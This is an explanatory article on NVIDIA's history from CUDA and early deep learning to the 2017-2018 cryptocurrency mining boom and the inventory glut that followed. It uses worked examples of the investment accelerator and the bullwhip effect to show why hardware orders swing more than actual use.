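# NVIDIA from cryptocurrency mining to AI chips, and what its history shows about booms in hardware demand

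## What NVIDIA sells and why equipment orders swing

NVIDIA is an American company that designs processors for video games, scientific computing and artificial intelligence. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and ran it until he resigned in November 2026. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, has been interim chief executive since then, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*. Its main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations at once. NVIDIA first made GPUs for games, but buyers later found other uses for them. Two of those uses led to booms in demand, cryptocurrency mining in 2017 and again from 2020 to 2022, and AI since then. NVIDIA had no control over how long miners would keep buying, and it has little over how long AI companies will. More revenue is now at stake, as NVIDIA took in $115.8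 billion in the three months to October 25, 2026.

### One architecture, several uses

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, has a small number of fast cores that work through varied instructions. A GPU has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same instruction to different numbers at the same time. This design suits games, because redrawing a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels 60 times a second means computing about 124 million colors every second, mostly independently of one another. It also suits mining, in which a computer makes vast numbers of independent guesses at a number that passes a fixed test. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, run well on GPUs too, because they mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and a GPU can compute the entries of the result in parallel.

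The *Business* section of NVIDIA's latest annual report describes one programmable architecture that the company uses in several multi-billion-dollar markets, with different software for each. Research on the architecture therefore benefits all of them. The finished products still differ greatly. A gamer buys one card for a home computer, while a data center may buy a liquid-cooled system that joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

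The main alternative to a GPU is an application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC, a chip built for one task, such as mining Bitcoin. An ASIC can do that task more efficiently than a GPU, but it is of little use for anything else, while a GPU's owner can switch it to other work.

### Ordering early and selling through others

NVIDIA owns no chip factories. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung make the silicon wafers that hold its chips. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai assemble and test the products. NVIDIA avoids the cost of building plants, but it has to reserve other companies' capacity well before it knows what it will sell. It tells investors that in periods of growth it may place non-cancellable orders for components earlier than it used to, and pay premiums or deposits to secure them.

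These promises to buy, or supply commitments, have grown quickly. NVIDIA put them at $50.3 billion in October 2025. Three months later they were $95.2 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, and the company had secured supply to meet demand "beyond the next several quarters". By October 2026 they had reached $390 billion, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing.

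Outsourcing production keeps factories off NVIDIA's books but leaves it with much of the risk of misjudging demand. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to export the H20, one of NVIDIA's AI chips, to China. Demand for the chip shrank, and NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchases it had already committed to.

NVIDIA also reaches users through intermediaries, including server makers, system integrators, distributors, and the companies that build graphics cards around its GPUs and sell them to shops. NVIDIA has already counted a card in a distributor's warehouse as revenue. If distributors take 100 cards in a quarter and the public buys 90, NVIDIA reports the sale of 100, and the other ten become channel inventory, meaning goods that the manufacturer has sold but no user has bought. Distributors can then order ten fewer cards the next quarter even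 if the public buys 90 again. Analysts call what distributors take "sell-in" and what users buy "sell-through", and the two can differ for several quarters.

NVIDIA's fiscal year can also cause confusion because it ends in late January and is named for the year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ran from January 27, 2025 to January 25, 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Form 10-K* (2026), so it nearly matches calendar 2025. The fiscal year normally has 52 weeks, but NVIDIA adds a week every few years to stay in step with the calendar. The current quarter, the fourth of fiscal 2027, has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer. NVIDIA forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter, 12% more than in the previous one, but weekly revenue would rise only about 4% because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13.

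### Why orders swing more than use

A cloud company buys data-center GPUs for the computing time it can rent out, and a cryptocurrency miner buys GPUs for the coins. Demand for GPUs therefore depends on demand for what buyers produce with them, which economists call derived demand. When such a good also lasts for years, orders for it swing much more than its use does.

Equipment orders swing because of what economists call the investment accelerator (unrelated to AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models). In any year, customers order enough units to replace the ones that wear out, plus enough to cover any growth in use. Orders therefore depend more on how fast use is growing than on how high it is. J. Maurice Clark's *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand* (1917) was an early description of this effect.

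Suppose customers run 100 GPUs and replace 20% of them each year. As long as use stands still, they order 20 a year. Then use jumps and they want 150, so they order 20 replacements and 50 additional units, 70 in all. The next year use grows by another 10%, to 165. Now they need 30 replacements and only 15 additional units, or 45. Orders have fallen by 36% in a year when use reached a record. Other second years would have gone like this:

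| Units in use after the second year | Replacements due | Units added or dropped | Orders | Change from 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 30 | +40 | 70 | none |
| 165 | 30 | +15 | 45 | −36% |
| 150 | 30 | 0 | 30 | −57% |
| 120 | 30 | −30 | 0 | −100% |

Use has to grow by a further 27% just to keep orders flat. If use falls by 20%, customers need no new units, because they don't have to replace the ones that wear out.

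An essay in *On Freedom and Free Enterprise* (1956), a volume in honor of Ludwig von Mises, criticizes the rule using a similar table, in which a 10% rise in consumer demand first doubles equipment orders and then halves them. It objects that the rule rests on unrealistic assumptions, starting with the idea that each equipment industry serves only one consumer industry. This objection has some force for a GPU maker, since gamers may buy chips that miners no longer want. Customers can also delay replacing old machines, which would make orders fall further than in the table. And if each new chip does more work than the one it replaces, customers need fewer of them. The example shows only the direction of the effect and its rough size.

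A shortage can delay the drop in sales. If the manufacturer can deliver only 50 of the 70 units in the first year, customers end that year with 130 GPUs. If they still want 165 a year later, they need 26 replacements and 35 additional units, or 61 in all. Sales rise from 50 to 61, even though growth in the number of GPUs that customers want has slowed from 50% to 10%. If that number grows by 10% again in the third year, orders drop to about 50, and the slowdown only then shows up in the manufacturer's sales. Rising sales are therefore weak evidence that demand is still accelerating when the manufacturer is filling a backlog.

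### The bullwhip effect

The accelerator effect acts on orders from final users. Distributors and server makers, which stand between those users and NVIDIA, can each add further swings. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997), the standard analysis of this pattern, defines the bullwhip effect as a distortion in which orders to a supplier vary more than the buyer's sales do, and the variation grows as it passes up the chain.

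Orders to a manufacturer can swing more than sales to the public just because a distributor keeps two months' sales in stock. A distributor who sells 100 cards a month keeps 200. When monthly sales rise to 120, he wants 240 in stock, so he orders 160 from the manufacturer: 120 to replace what he sold and 40 to add to his stock. When sales fall back to 100, he needs only 200 in stock, so he orders 60.

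Lee and colleagues proved a general version. In their model, demand D in each period equals a constant, plus a fraction ρ of the previous period's demand, plus a random shock:

D(t) = d + ρ·D(t−1) + u(t)

A high ρ means that a good month usually precedes another good month, so a sensible buyer raises the forecast after a surge and orders extra. Let v be the number of periods between order and delivery. For ρ between 0 and 1, their result comes to

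variance of orders ÷ variance of sales = 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(v+1))(1 − ρ^(v+2)) ÷ (1 − ρ)

With ρ at 0.8 and no delay, the variance of orders is about 1.6 times that of sales. With a delay of five periods, the ratio is about 5.7. Most of the extra variation in the second case comes from the delay, and advanced chips have long lead times. The model leaves out capacity limits and lets buyers return surplus stock for free, so these ratios are not estimates for NVIDIA.

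Two other causes in the paper are buyers' habits of saving up orders to place once a month and of stocking up when prices are low. The remaining cause, rationing, is the most relevant to a chip boom.

Suppose a manufacturer can fill only half its orders and gives each customer half of what that customer asked for. A customer who expects this and needs 100 units will ask for 200. Others do the same, so the shortage looks worse than it is and everyone has a reason to ask for still more. When supply catches up, the extra orders disappear. John Sterman ran an experiment in which people played the parts of firms in a beer supply chain, and attributed the swings in orders to players' misjudgments. Lee and colleagues later showed that buyers who calculate correctly will also over-order when they expect rationing. They concluded that orders placed during a shortage give a manufacturer little information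 and may even be misleading.

*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997) collects cases of the effect. In the 1980s, computer makers who feared a shortage of memory chips placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and canceled the rest. Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer and could not tell real orders from phantom ones. When it lifted the limits, many resellers canceled, and surplus stock and unneeded capacity cost the company millions of dollars. The effect can also show up in a company's earnings, as it did at Motorola. Phone distributors had run short at Christmas in 1992 and 1993, so toward the end of 1994 they ordered far too many handsets. Motorola reported record fourth-quarter earnings in January 1995, but its shares fell almost 10% when investors realized that dealers had not yet sold the phones.

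Anecdotes like these tend to be about the worst cases, and a careful measurement found a smaller effect. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* models a chain of one supplier and 73 stores, using transactions in 3,251 products over 1,370 days. Stores rushed to build up their own stocks when they saw scarcity coming, which raised measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%. Chip buyers may well over-order by more, because capacity is expensive and takes a long time to add. Goncalves (2002), in *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?*, points out that shortages often arise in such industries and can end in surplus capacity and stock. One of his examples is the microprocessor shortage of 1995, when Intel and AMD had to allocate their chips among customers.

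Lee and colleagues recommend that a supplier track its customers' sales and stocks instead of relying on their orders. In a shortage, it can ration according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers, which removes the reward for inflating orders. It can also limit how much customers may revise an order as delivery approaches. These measures help with distortion within the supply chain, but not with a real fall in final use.

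### When old equipment competes with new

If a use for the equipment ends, its owners can sell it to other customers. In the earlier example of customers with 150 GPUs, the owners of 50 might no longer need them and sell them. The remaining customers run 100 GPUs and replace 20 a year, so the used ones could in principle cover two and a half years of replacements. The manufacturer would then lose some orders from the remaining customers as well as the orders of those who left.

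In practice a used chip displaces less than one new one. It may be worn, it often has no warranty, and an older design usually needs more electricity for the same work. How much less it displaces depends heavily on how fast new chips improve. NVIDIA advertises a cost per token (the small unit of text in which AI models read and write) up to ten times lower on its Rubin systems than on Blackwell, the previous generation. If customers get anything near that, they will want a steep discount on the older system. Even so, some buyers will consider a used card if the price is low enough, and the manufacturer may have to cut the price of new ones to keep those buyers.

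The versatility of a GPU makes this worse for the company that sells it, because a GPU used for mining can go into a gamer's computer the next week. An ASIC miner is nearly worthless once mining stops paying, which hurts its owner but not companies that sell graphics cards. Large AI systems fall in between. A liquid-cooled rack of 72 GPUs is unsuitable for a home, so its owner would try to sell it to another data center or rent out its computing time at the market price. Cheap rentals can also reduce sales of new chips, because customers who can rent enough computing time have less reason to buy.

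## From games to general computing and deep learning, 2006 to 2016

In 2006 NVIDIA made most of its money from GPUs, chips that drew images on PCs. Growth in the PC market was flattening, and directors worried that the company would always be fighting Intel there. Mark Stevens, who joined the board in 1993, recalls this in *Nvidia*, a Sequoia Capital podcast recorded a year after ChatGPT's release. NVIDIA wanted a market that no one else was in. Its GPUs were already programmable, and in 2006 it released CUDA, a software platform for running general calculations on them. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, later became the most important use, but only a few university groups worked on it at the time.

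### What CUDA changed

Before CUDA, GPUs had the arithmetic power that scientists wanted, but scientists could use it only through graphics software. BTW Media's *Jensen Huang's Long CUDA Bet Turned the GPU Into a Computing Platform* notes that a researcher in molecular dynamics or medical imaging had to learn how a graphics system works before doing any calculation.

Suppose a chemist in 2005 wanted to use a GPU to add two lists of a million numbers. She would store each list as an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with a number in place of each pixel's color. Then she would write a shader, the kind of small program that games use to compute a pixel's color, to add the numbers at the same position in the two images. When she had the GPU draw a rectangle of a million pixels, it would run the shader once per pixel, and she could read the finished picture back as a list of sums. This method worked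 well for adding lists but not for many other calculations, because a shader could write only to its own pixel and could not pass intermediate results to its neighbors.

With CUDA, the chemist writes an ordinary function in a version of the C programming language. The function takes a position in the two lists and adds the numbers at that position. Her program copies the lists to the card's memory, starts a million copies of the function (called threads), each with a different position, and copies the sums back. Threads can write anywhere in the card's memory, and groups of them can share results through a small, fast memory on the chip and wait for one another. This makes it much easier to write a simulation of molecules, in which each atom's motion depends on the atoms around it.

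A programmer using CUDA still has to divide her problem into thousands of parallel pieces. Andrew Ng, who led a deep learning group at Stanford, remembers his students telling him that CUDA was "not that easy to program". But it let them use a GPU without having to write their calculations as graphics operations.

NVIDIA chose to put CUDA on its GeForce gaming cards as well as its expensive professional cards, so a student could buy a parallel computer at an electronics shop. Chris Malachowsky, one of NVIDIA's founders, recalls hearing of graduate students who did that. Huang visited a quantum chemist at National Taiwan University who had filled a closet with GeForce cards, cooled them with household fans and called the result his personal supercomputer. Gamers' purchases had in effect paid for the mass production of scientific equipment. Each gaming card sold also gave programmers another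 reason to write for CUDA, and the software that accumulated later became a barrier to rival chipmakers.

### The cost, and the slump of 2008 and 2009

NVIDIA did not report CUDA's cost separately. The research totals in its *Annual Report* for fiscal 2008 and 2009 also covered games, mobile chips and other projects, so they show only the company's overall research spending.

| Fiscal year (ended in January) | Revenue | Research spending | Research as share of revenue | Gross margin | Net income |
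|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $2,376m | $357m | 15% | 38.3% | $301m |
| 2007 | $3,069m | $554m | 18% | 42.4% | $449m |
| 2008 | $4,098m | $692m | 17% | 45.6% | $798m |
| 2009 | $3,425m | $856m | 25% | 34.3% | −$30m |

Research spending rose 2.4-fold in three years. It jumped to 25% of revenue in fiscal 2009, but about half of that jump came from the fall in revenue rather than higher spending.

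Huang has since described CUDA as a near-disaster for the company's finances. OnMSFT quotes him as saying that it raised costs by 50% when gross margin was 35%, and that NVIDIA's market value sank to about $1.5 billion. The company's accounts from the time only partly support this. Operating expenses rose 48% in fiscal 2007, the year of CUDA's release, but sales grew so quickly that net income rose 49%. Gross margin did not fall to around 35% until fiscal 2009, during the financial crisis. Even at that year's lowest share price, $5.75, the company was worth about $3.2 billion, roughly twice Huang's figure.

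NVIDIA lost $30 million in fiscal 2009 and $68 million in fiscal 2010, mostly for reasons other than CUDA. NVIDIA's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* (2010) lists large unrelated charges in both years. The company set aside $196 million in fiscal 2009 for notebook chips that were failing because of weak materials, and took a further net charge of $95.9 million the next year. It also took a charge of $140.2 million in fiscal 2010 when it bought back employees' stock options. Without these three charges, it would have made an operating profit of roughly $125 million in fiscal 2009 and $137 million in fiscal 2010. Both figures are still far below the $836 million of fiscal 2008, and the recession accounts for much of the difference.

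The worst quarter ran from November 2008 to January 2009, when revenue fell 60% from a year earlier to $481 million. Sramana Mitra (2009) reported that analysts had expected $587 million, even though a month earlier NVIDIA had cut its own forecast by about half. Part of the drop came from distributors and shops running down their stocks, which Marvin Burkett, then chief financial officer, said had fallen from almost three months of sales to slightly more than one. NVIDIA's revenue therefore fell further than sales to users did. NVIDIA was left with too much stock of its own and wrote down more than $50 million of it, compared with the usual $5 million to $10 million a quarter.

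Huang kept funding CUDA anyway. On the earnings call of February 10, 2009 (123jump, *NVIDIA Q4 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2009), he set a target of cutting quarterly operating expenses by $35 million from about $300 million, and Burkett described a near-freeze on hiring. Yet one of Huang's three objectives for the year was to "revolutionize computing with CUDA and Tesla". (Tesla was NVIDIA's brand of GPUs for scientific computing.) He said that CUDA had more than 25,000 developers and that over 100 universities taught parallel computing with it. One customer, TechniScan, had used it to cut the time for a breast-scan analysis from three hours to 16 minutes.

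NVIDIA's shares fell more than 85% between their peak in the autumn of 2007 and their low in the winter of 2008 to 2009. Over the year to January 2009 they lost 69%, while an index of American chip stocks lost about 40%. The defective chips and the company's dependence on PCs could explain much of the difference, and it is hard to say how much CUDA added to investors' gloom. Patrick Wang and Daniel Ernst, the analysts who opened the questions on the February call, asked about the sales forecast, price competition and weak demand for PCs, but not about CUDA. The shares then doubled in the year to January 2010, long before deep learning brought in any significant revenue.

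### Why neural networks suit a GPU

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. To train the network, a computer runs a batch of examples through it, measures the errors, works backward to find how much each weight contributed to them, and changes the weights slightly before taking the next batch.

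A neural network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so a batch of 100 images requires 100 million multiplications. These make up 100,000 sums that don't depend on one another, so a GPU can work on thousands of them at once. It can also reuse each weight for all 100 images, which saves time because fetching a number from memory is slower than multiplying it. Working backward through the layer during training involves the same kind of arithmetic. Batches must run in order because each starts with the weights left by the previous one, but a single batch contains enough parallel work to keep a GPU busy.

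Ng and his students began pushing this idea around 2008. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, built a GPU server in his dorm room, and the group ran its first deep learning experiments on it. Ng recalls speedups of 10 and even 100 times. He also credits the growth in available data, which NVIDIA had no part in and which finally made large networks worth training.

### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto showed in 2012 how much the combination could achieve. They entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The network had eight layers and about 60 million weights, and they trained it on 1.2 million labeled images.

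Five of the layers were convolutional, meaning they slide small filters over an image to detect patterns such as edges. The first layer alone applied 96 filters at 3,025 positions, which required 290,400 independent sums and about 105 million multiplications per photograph.

The Toronto group did this on two GeForce GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost about $500 each at launch. Each had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers split the network between them. Training took five to six days, during which the cards went through the full image set about 90 times, at roughly 230 images a second. At a tenth of that speed, a single run would have taken about eight weeks, and researchers need many runs to find a design that works.

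Each program in the competition could make five guesses per photograph. The Toronto entry missed the right label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, but one network alone had an error rate of about 18%. The network's size depended mainly on the cards' memory and how long the researchers were willing to wait for training. They expected better results from faster GPUs and more data alone. NVIDIA sold faster GPUs every year or two, which made researchers like these very promising customers.

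### From gaming cards to AI systems

Huang says NVIDIA then sought out AI researchers all over the world. In 2014 it released cuDNN, a library of routines for the operations neural networks use most. Krizhevsky had written his own GPU code for convolutions, but with cuDNN, deep learning software developers could call NVIDIA's routines instead. NVIDIA could tune these routines for each new chip, so researchers got faster training from a new GPU without rewriting their programs.

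Two years later NVIDIA began selling a complete AI computer, the DGX-1, which held eight of its data-center GPUs and cost $129,000. NVIDIA claimed it could do the work of hundreds of conventional servers, though the number would vary with the task. The company shipped the machine to universities, research organizations and multinationals, and linked 124 of them into its own supercomputer.

Revenue took longer to respond. NVIDIA gives these figures in its annual report for fiscal 2017:

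| Fiscal year | Roughly calendar | Data Center revenue | Gaming revenue | Total revenue | Data Center share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2014 | $317m | $2,058m | $4,682m | 7% |
| 2016 | 2015 | $339m | $2,818m | $5,010m | 7% |
| 2017 | 2016 | $830m | $4,060m | $6,910m | 12% |

Data Center revenue is an imperfect measure of AI sales. It includes GPUs for scientific supercomputers and GRID, a product for running graphics-heavy office software remotely, but excludes gaming cards that researchers bought for AI, as the Toronto group had done. Growth was uneven. NVIDIA's *2015 Annual Review* (2015) reported 60% growth in its Tesla and GRID businesses for fiscal 2015, but Data Center revenue grew only 7% in fiscal 2016. It then rose 145% in fiscal 2017, which NVIDIA's *2017 Annual Report* (2017) attributed to AI.

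Data Center revenue reached $296 million in the three months to January 2017, triple the $97 million of a year earlier, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2017 Results* (2017). Gaming revenue in the same quarter was $1,348 million. Over the full year, gaming revenue grew by $1,242 million, two and a half times the dollar growth in Data Center revenue. Just before the 2017 mining boom, NVIDIA was therefore still mainly a games company, with a small AI business that was growing very fast. Its Data Center revenue for all of fiscal 2017 was less than its average daily revenue in the quarter to October 2026.

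### Foresight or luck

Stevens says Huang likes to describe such bets as investments in "zero billion dollar markets", and Ng credits Huang with committing a large company to AI early. Wccftech's *NVIDIA CEO Reveals How the Company Survived an Existential Threat* recounts that Huang expected no quick return from putting CUDA on gaming cards. All these accounts date from after the AI boom began, and people tend to remember a successful bet as bolder and clearer than it was. NVIDIA's statements from before 2012 are better evidence of what it foresaw.

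The February 2009 call supports Huang's claim that he protected CUDA in a terrible quarter. But the uses he listed were in fields such as chemistry, medical imaging and finance. He did not mention neural networks, although Ng's group was already working on them. NVIDIA's annual review for 2012 still emphasized supercomputers. Of the world's top 500, 35 used its GPUs, three times as many as a year before. Researchers seem to have found the AI market before NVIDIA did. Huang recalls that Hinton's group, Ng's group and Yann LeCun's group at New York University all contacted the company at about the same time.

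CUDA was also one of several bets. In its *2011 Annual Report* (2011), NVIDIA told shareholders that it had set out about five years earlier to build both parallel and mobile processors, because it expected power to limit data centers and battery life to matter in mobile devices. The prediction about data centers has held up very well, but the mobile chips did badly. The Tegra division, which made them and later turned toward cars, had operating losses totaling about $500 million over fiscal 2015 to 2017, and NVIDIA spent another $134 million closing its phone-modem business.

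NVIDIA deserves credit for seeing that parallel computing would have important uses outside graphics, and for paying to make it widely available before it knew what all of them were. AMD also sold powerful gaming GPUs, so good hardware alone would not have given NVIDIA its position in AI. From the company's point of view, it was mostly luck that deep learning became the biggest use and took off when it did. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2016, more than nine years after CUDA's release, NVIDIA's Data Center revenue grew 7% to $339 million, and a skeptical shareholder could still have called CUDA an expensive side project.

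## The mining boom of 2017 and the glut that followed

At the start of 2017, cryptocurrency miners bought too few of NVIDIA's gaming cards to matter. By early 2018, they were buying so many that gamers struggled to find one at a normal price. By the following winter, the boom was over, and NVIDIA's gaming revenue had fallen by almost half in a single quarter.

### How mining works

Thousands of computers, rather than a central bank, keep the accounts for Bitcoin and for ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Each computer holds a copy of the ledger, and they need a way to agree on which transactions come next. Bitcoin's computers agree through proof of work, as Ethereum's did until September 2022. Anyone can add the next batch of transactions, called a block, by first solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computing.

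To solve the puzzle, a miner's computer combines the block with an arbitrary number and runs both through a hash function, a fixed calculation whose output looks random. If the output falls below a threshold, the miner adds the block to the ledger and collects newly issued coins and users' fees. Otherwise the computer changes the number and tries again. Nobody knows a shortcut, so a miner's chance of solving the puzzle first depends on how many guesses their machines make per second compared with everyone else's. The network adjusts the threshold to keep blocks arriving at a steady pace, so when miners add computers, the puzzle gets harder and the number of coins issued each day hardly changes.

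Bitcoin's hash function is a short series of operations that needs almost no memory, so a designer can build it directly into silicon and fill a chip with nothing but copies of it. These chips, called ASICs, reached the market in 2013 and made far more guesses per unit of electricity than a GPU could. Because all miners compete for the same coins, people mining Bitcoin with GPUs soon earned less than they paid for power.

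Ethereum's developers chose a function that relies on memory instead. Each guess takes 64 reads of 128 bytes from random places in a table, which by 2018 was larger than 2 gigabytes. The table is too large to fit on the processor, so the computer has to fetch the data from separate memory chips. A good gaming card of the time could read about 256 gigabytes a second. Each guess uses about 8,200 bytes, so the card could make at most 31 million guesses a second, however fast its arithmetic was. An ASIC faces the same limit and needs similar memory chips to match the card. Specialized Ethereum machines went on sale in 2018, but they had a much smaller advantage over graphics cards than Bitcoin's ASICs.

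Gaming cards have fast memory because games need it, and mass production keeps them fairly cheap. Investors who later sued NVIDIA argued in their complaint, which appears in the Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), that GeForce cards were very good at mining and cost a fraction of what NVIDIA's chips for scientific computing did. Miners therefore wanted the same cards as gamers.

### What a card earned

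A miner's daily profit from one card is

profit = (card's guesses per second ÷ network's guesses per second) × coins issued per day × coin price − electricity

Ether cost nearly $800 on January 1, 2018, according to *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), the order that settled a case brought by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The other inputs below are round assumptions chosen to resemble conditions in early and late 2018. They describe a $500 card that makes 30 million guesses a second and draws 150 watts, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

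| | January 2018 | November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Ether price | $800 | $150 |
| Ether issued per day | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Network's guesses per second | 160 trillion | 240 trillion |
| Card's share, in ether per day | 0.00375 | 0.0025 |
| Income per day | $3.00 | $0.375 |
| Electricity per day | $0.36 | $0.36 |
| Profit per day | $2.64 | $0.015 |
| Time to earn back $500 | 189 days | about 91 years |

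The coin price falls by 81% in this example, but profit falls by more than 99%. Part of the difference comes from the larger network, which cuts the card's share of the coins by a third. The rest comes from electricity, which costs the same whatever ether is worth. At 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, the November miner would lose money.

The January payback time also depends on earnings staying constant. If profit instead fell steadily to the November level over 300 days, someone who bought the card in January would have earned back only about $400, but could still break even by selling the used card to a gamer for $100.

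### Why card demand follows the coin price

Miners reduce one another's profits because they share a fixed number of coins. In the January example, they share 20,000 ether a day, worth $16 million, whether they run one million cards or ten million. If the network doubled in size, each card's income would halve to $1.50 a day and its payback time would rise from 189 days to 439.

Suppose miners will buy a $500 card only if it can pay for itself in 250 days, which takes $2 of profit a day. With electricity, each card then has to bring in $2.36. The number of cards that miners want is

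cards wanted = (coins issued per day × coin price) ÷ (electricity per card + profit required per card)

With ether at $800, this comes to 6.78 million cards. The January network had the computing power of 5.33 million such cards, so miners would buy another 1.45 million. What they bought after that would depend on where the price went next:

| Next ether price | Cards wanted | New cards bought |
|---|---|---|
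| $1,000 | 8.47 million | 1.69 million |
| $800 | 6.78 million | none |
| $600 | 5.08 million | none |

This is the investment accelerator, with a volatile coin price in place of ordinary growth in use. Once ether stops rising, miners buy new cards only to replace broken ones. But once they own 6.78 million cards, they will keep running them as long as the income covers the cost of electricity, which it does until ether falls to about $122. Between $800 and $122, the network can look busy even though miners are buying no additional cards from NVIDIA.

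Real miners make the swings larger. They estimate a card's payback time from the current size of the network, but thousands of others may be ordering cards at the same time, and those cards will shrink everyone's share of the rewards when they arrive. Miners who expect ether to keep rising will also accept a longer payback time at today's price. A fast rise in a coin's price can therefore attract more cards than even the new price can support.

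### The boom and a product for miners

Ether rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during 2017. NVIDIA's gaming revenue grew 52% year over year in the three months to July 2017 and 25% in the following three months. The SEC found that some of the company's salespeople, particularly in China, believed mining was driving much of the extra demand for gaming products.

Senior managers wanted to sell to miners while protecting the gaming business and keeping enough cards for gamers. NVIDIA therefore launched a line of processors called CMP and marketed it to large mining operations. It reported CMP sales under "OEM and IP", the category for chips sold to computer makers and for licensing. CMP sales were $273 million in the fiscal year to January 2018, or 2.8% of revenue.

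The separate CMP line let NVIDIA count some sales to miners directly, but its accounts still recorded a GeForce card that a miner bought in a shop as a gaming sale. CMP could also do little about the shortage. The Next Platform described the cards as special variants of NVIDIA's ordinary GPUs, so when chips were scarce, making more cards for miners probably meant making fewer for gamers.

CMP sales peaked at $289 million in the three months to April 29, 2018, more than in the whole previous fiscal year and 9% of NVIDIA's revenue for the quarter. In the *NVDA Q1 2019 Earnings Call* (2018), held on May 10, Kress said that CMP had met most of the miners' demand, which let NVIDIA protect "the vast majority" of its limited gaming supply. Huang, however, said that miners had bought many of NVIDIA's GPUs and driven prices up, leaving many gamers unable to buy the new GeForce cards. The Next Platform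 estimated that miners might have spent as much as $350 million in the quarter, and the true figure was later the subject of a long dispute.

It makes sense that gamers lost out when prices rose. At $750, the card in the example above would still have paid for itself in 284 days at January's earnings, so an optimistic miner might have bought it. A gamer, who earns nothing from a card, would have been more likely to wait.

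Investors were happy with the boom while it lasted. Fortune (2018) reported that NVIDIA's shares had reached a record of more than $260 that week, over twice their price a year before. Analysts were already debating whether sales to data centers could make up for a fall in mining. Data Center revenue for the quarter was $701 million, less than analysts had expected but more than twice CMP sales.

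### From shortage to glut

In May Kress forecast that CMP sales would fall by about two-thirds in the next quarter, to roughly $100 million, but they fell to $18 million. According to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2019 Results*, the company had expected mining to contribute meaningfully for the whole year but then removed it from its forecasts.

The loss seemed to do little harm at first. CMP sales fell by $271 million, but total revenue fell by only $84 million because gaming, data centers and NVIDIA's other main businesses all had record sales.

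| Three months ended | Total revenue | Gaming revenue | CMP sales | NVIDIA's own inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 29, 2018 | $3,207m | $1,723m | $289m | $797m |
| July 29, 2018 | $3,123m | $1,805m | $18m | $1,090m |
| October 28, 2018 | $3,181m | $1,764m | negligible | $1,417m |
| January 27, 2019 | $2,205m | $954m | negligible | $1,570m |

The record gaming revenue overstated demand because it included cards that were still in the channel. NVIDIA acknowledged in its *2019 Annual Review* (2019) that for part of the fiscal year it had shipped more desktop gaming GPUs than users turned out to want. There had been a hint of this in May, when Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, pointed out on the earnings call that gaming revenue usually drops in the quarter to April but had barely moved this time. He attributed this to NVIDIA's efforts to refill the channel. Huang thought shortages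 had left "a fair amount of pent-up demand" among gamers, in which case the extra cards would have sold.

Rationing during the boom helps explain the surplus. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that makers of gaming machines had over-ordered to secure enough chips, which left too many graphics cards in the sales channel. Lee and colleagues had described this behavior two decades earlier. When supply improved in the spring, NVIDIA could fill the inflated orders just as miners stopped buying.

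NVIDIA revealed the problem on November 15, 2018. Revenue for the quarter to October was up 21% from a year earlier, but NVIDIA (2018) forecast only $2.70 billion for the next quarter. Analysts had expected $3.4 billion, according to Electronic Design's *Nvidia Trying to Deal with Oversupply of Graphics Chips*. Net income rose 12% from the previous quarter because of a tax benefit, but operating income fell 9%.

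The surplus consisted of mid-range cards from the Pascal generation, which NVIDIA was replacing with Turing. Kress expected the sales channel to take one or two quarters to clear the surplus. NVIDIA would sell hardly any mid-range gaming GPUs in the current quarter, and it suspended production of some parts. If distributors have two months' worth of excess stock and clear it over three months, the manufacturer ships only a third of its usual volume during that time, even if gamers buy as many cards as before.

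Fortune (2018) reported that Huang told analysts "the crypto hangover lasted longer than we expected" and that NVIDIA had been as surprised as anyone. The shares fell 18% on the results, according to Tech Monitor.

### The warning of January 2019

On January 28, 2019, a day after the quarter ended, NVIDIA cut its November forecast from $2.70 billion to $2.20 billion (NVIDIA, 2019). The shares fell another 14% (Pressman, 2019), bringing the combined loss from the two drops to 29%.

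The final results were close to the new forecast. Revenue was $2,205 million, 31% less than in the previous quarter, and gaming revenue fell 46% to $954 million. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2019 Results* shows that operating income fell further, by 72% to $294 million. The company kept spending on research and staff, so operating expenses rose by $50 million while gross profit dropped by $714 million. Net income of $567 million looks better only because it included a $230 million benefit from US tax reform.

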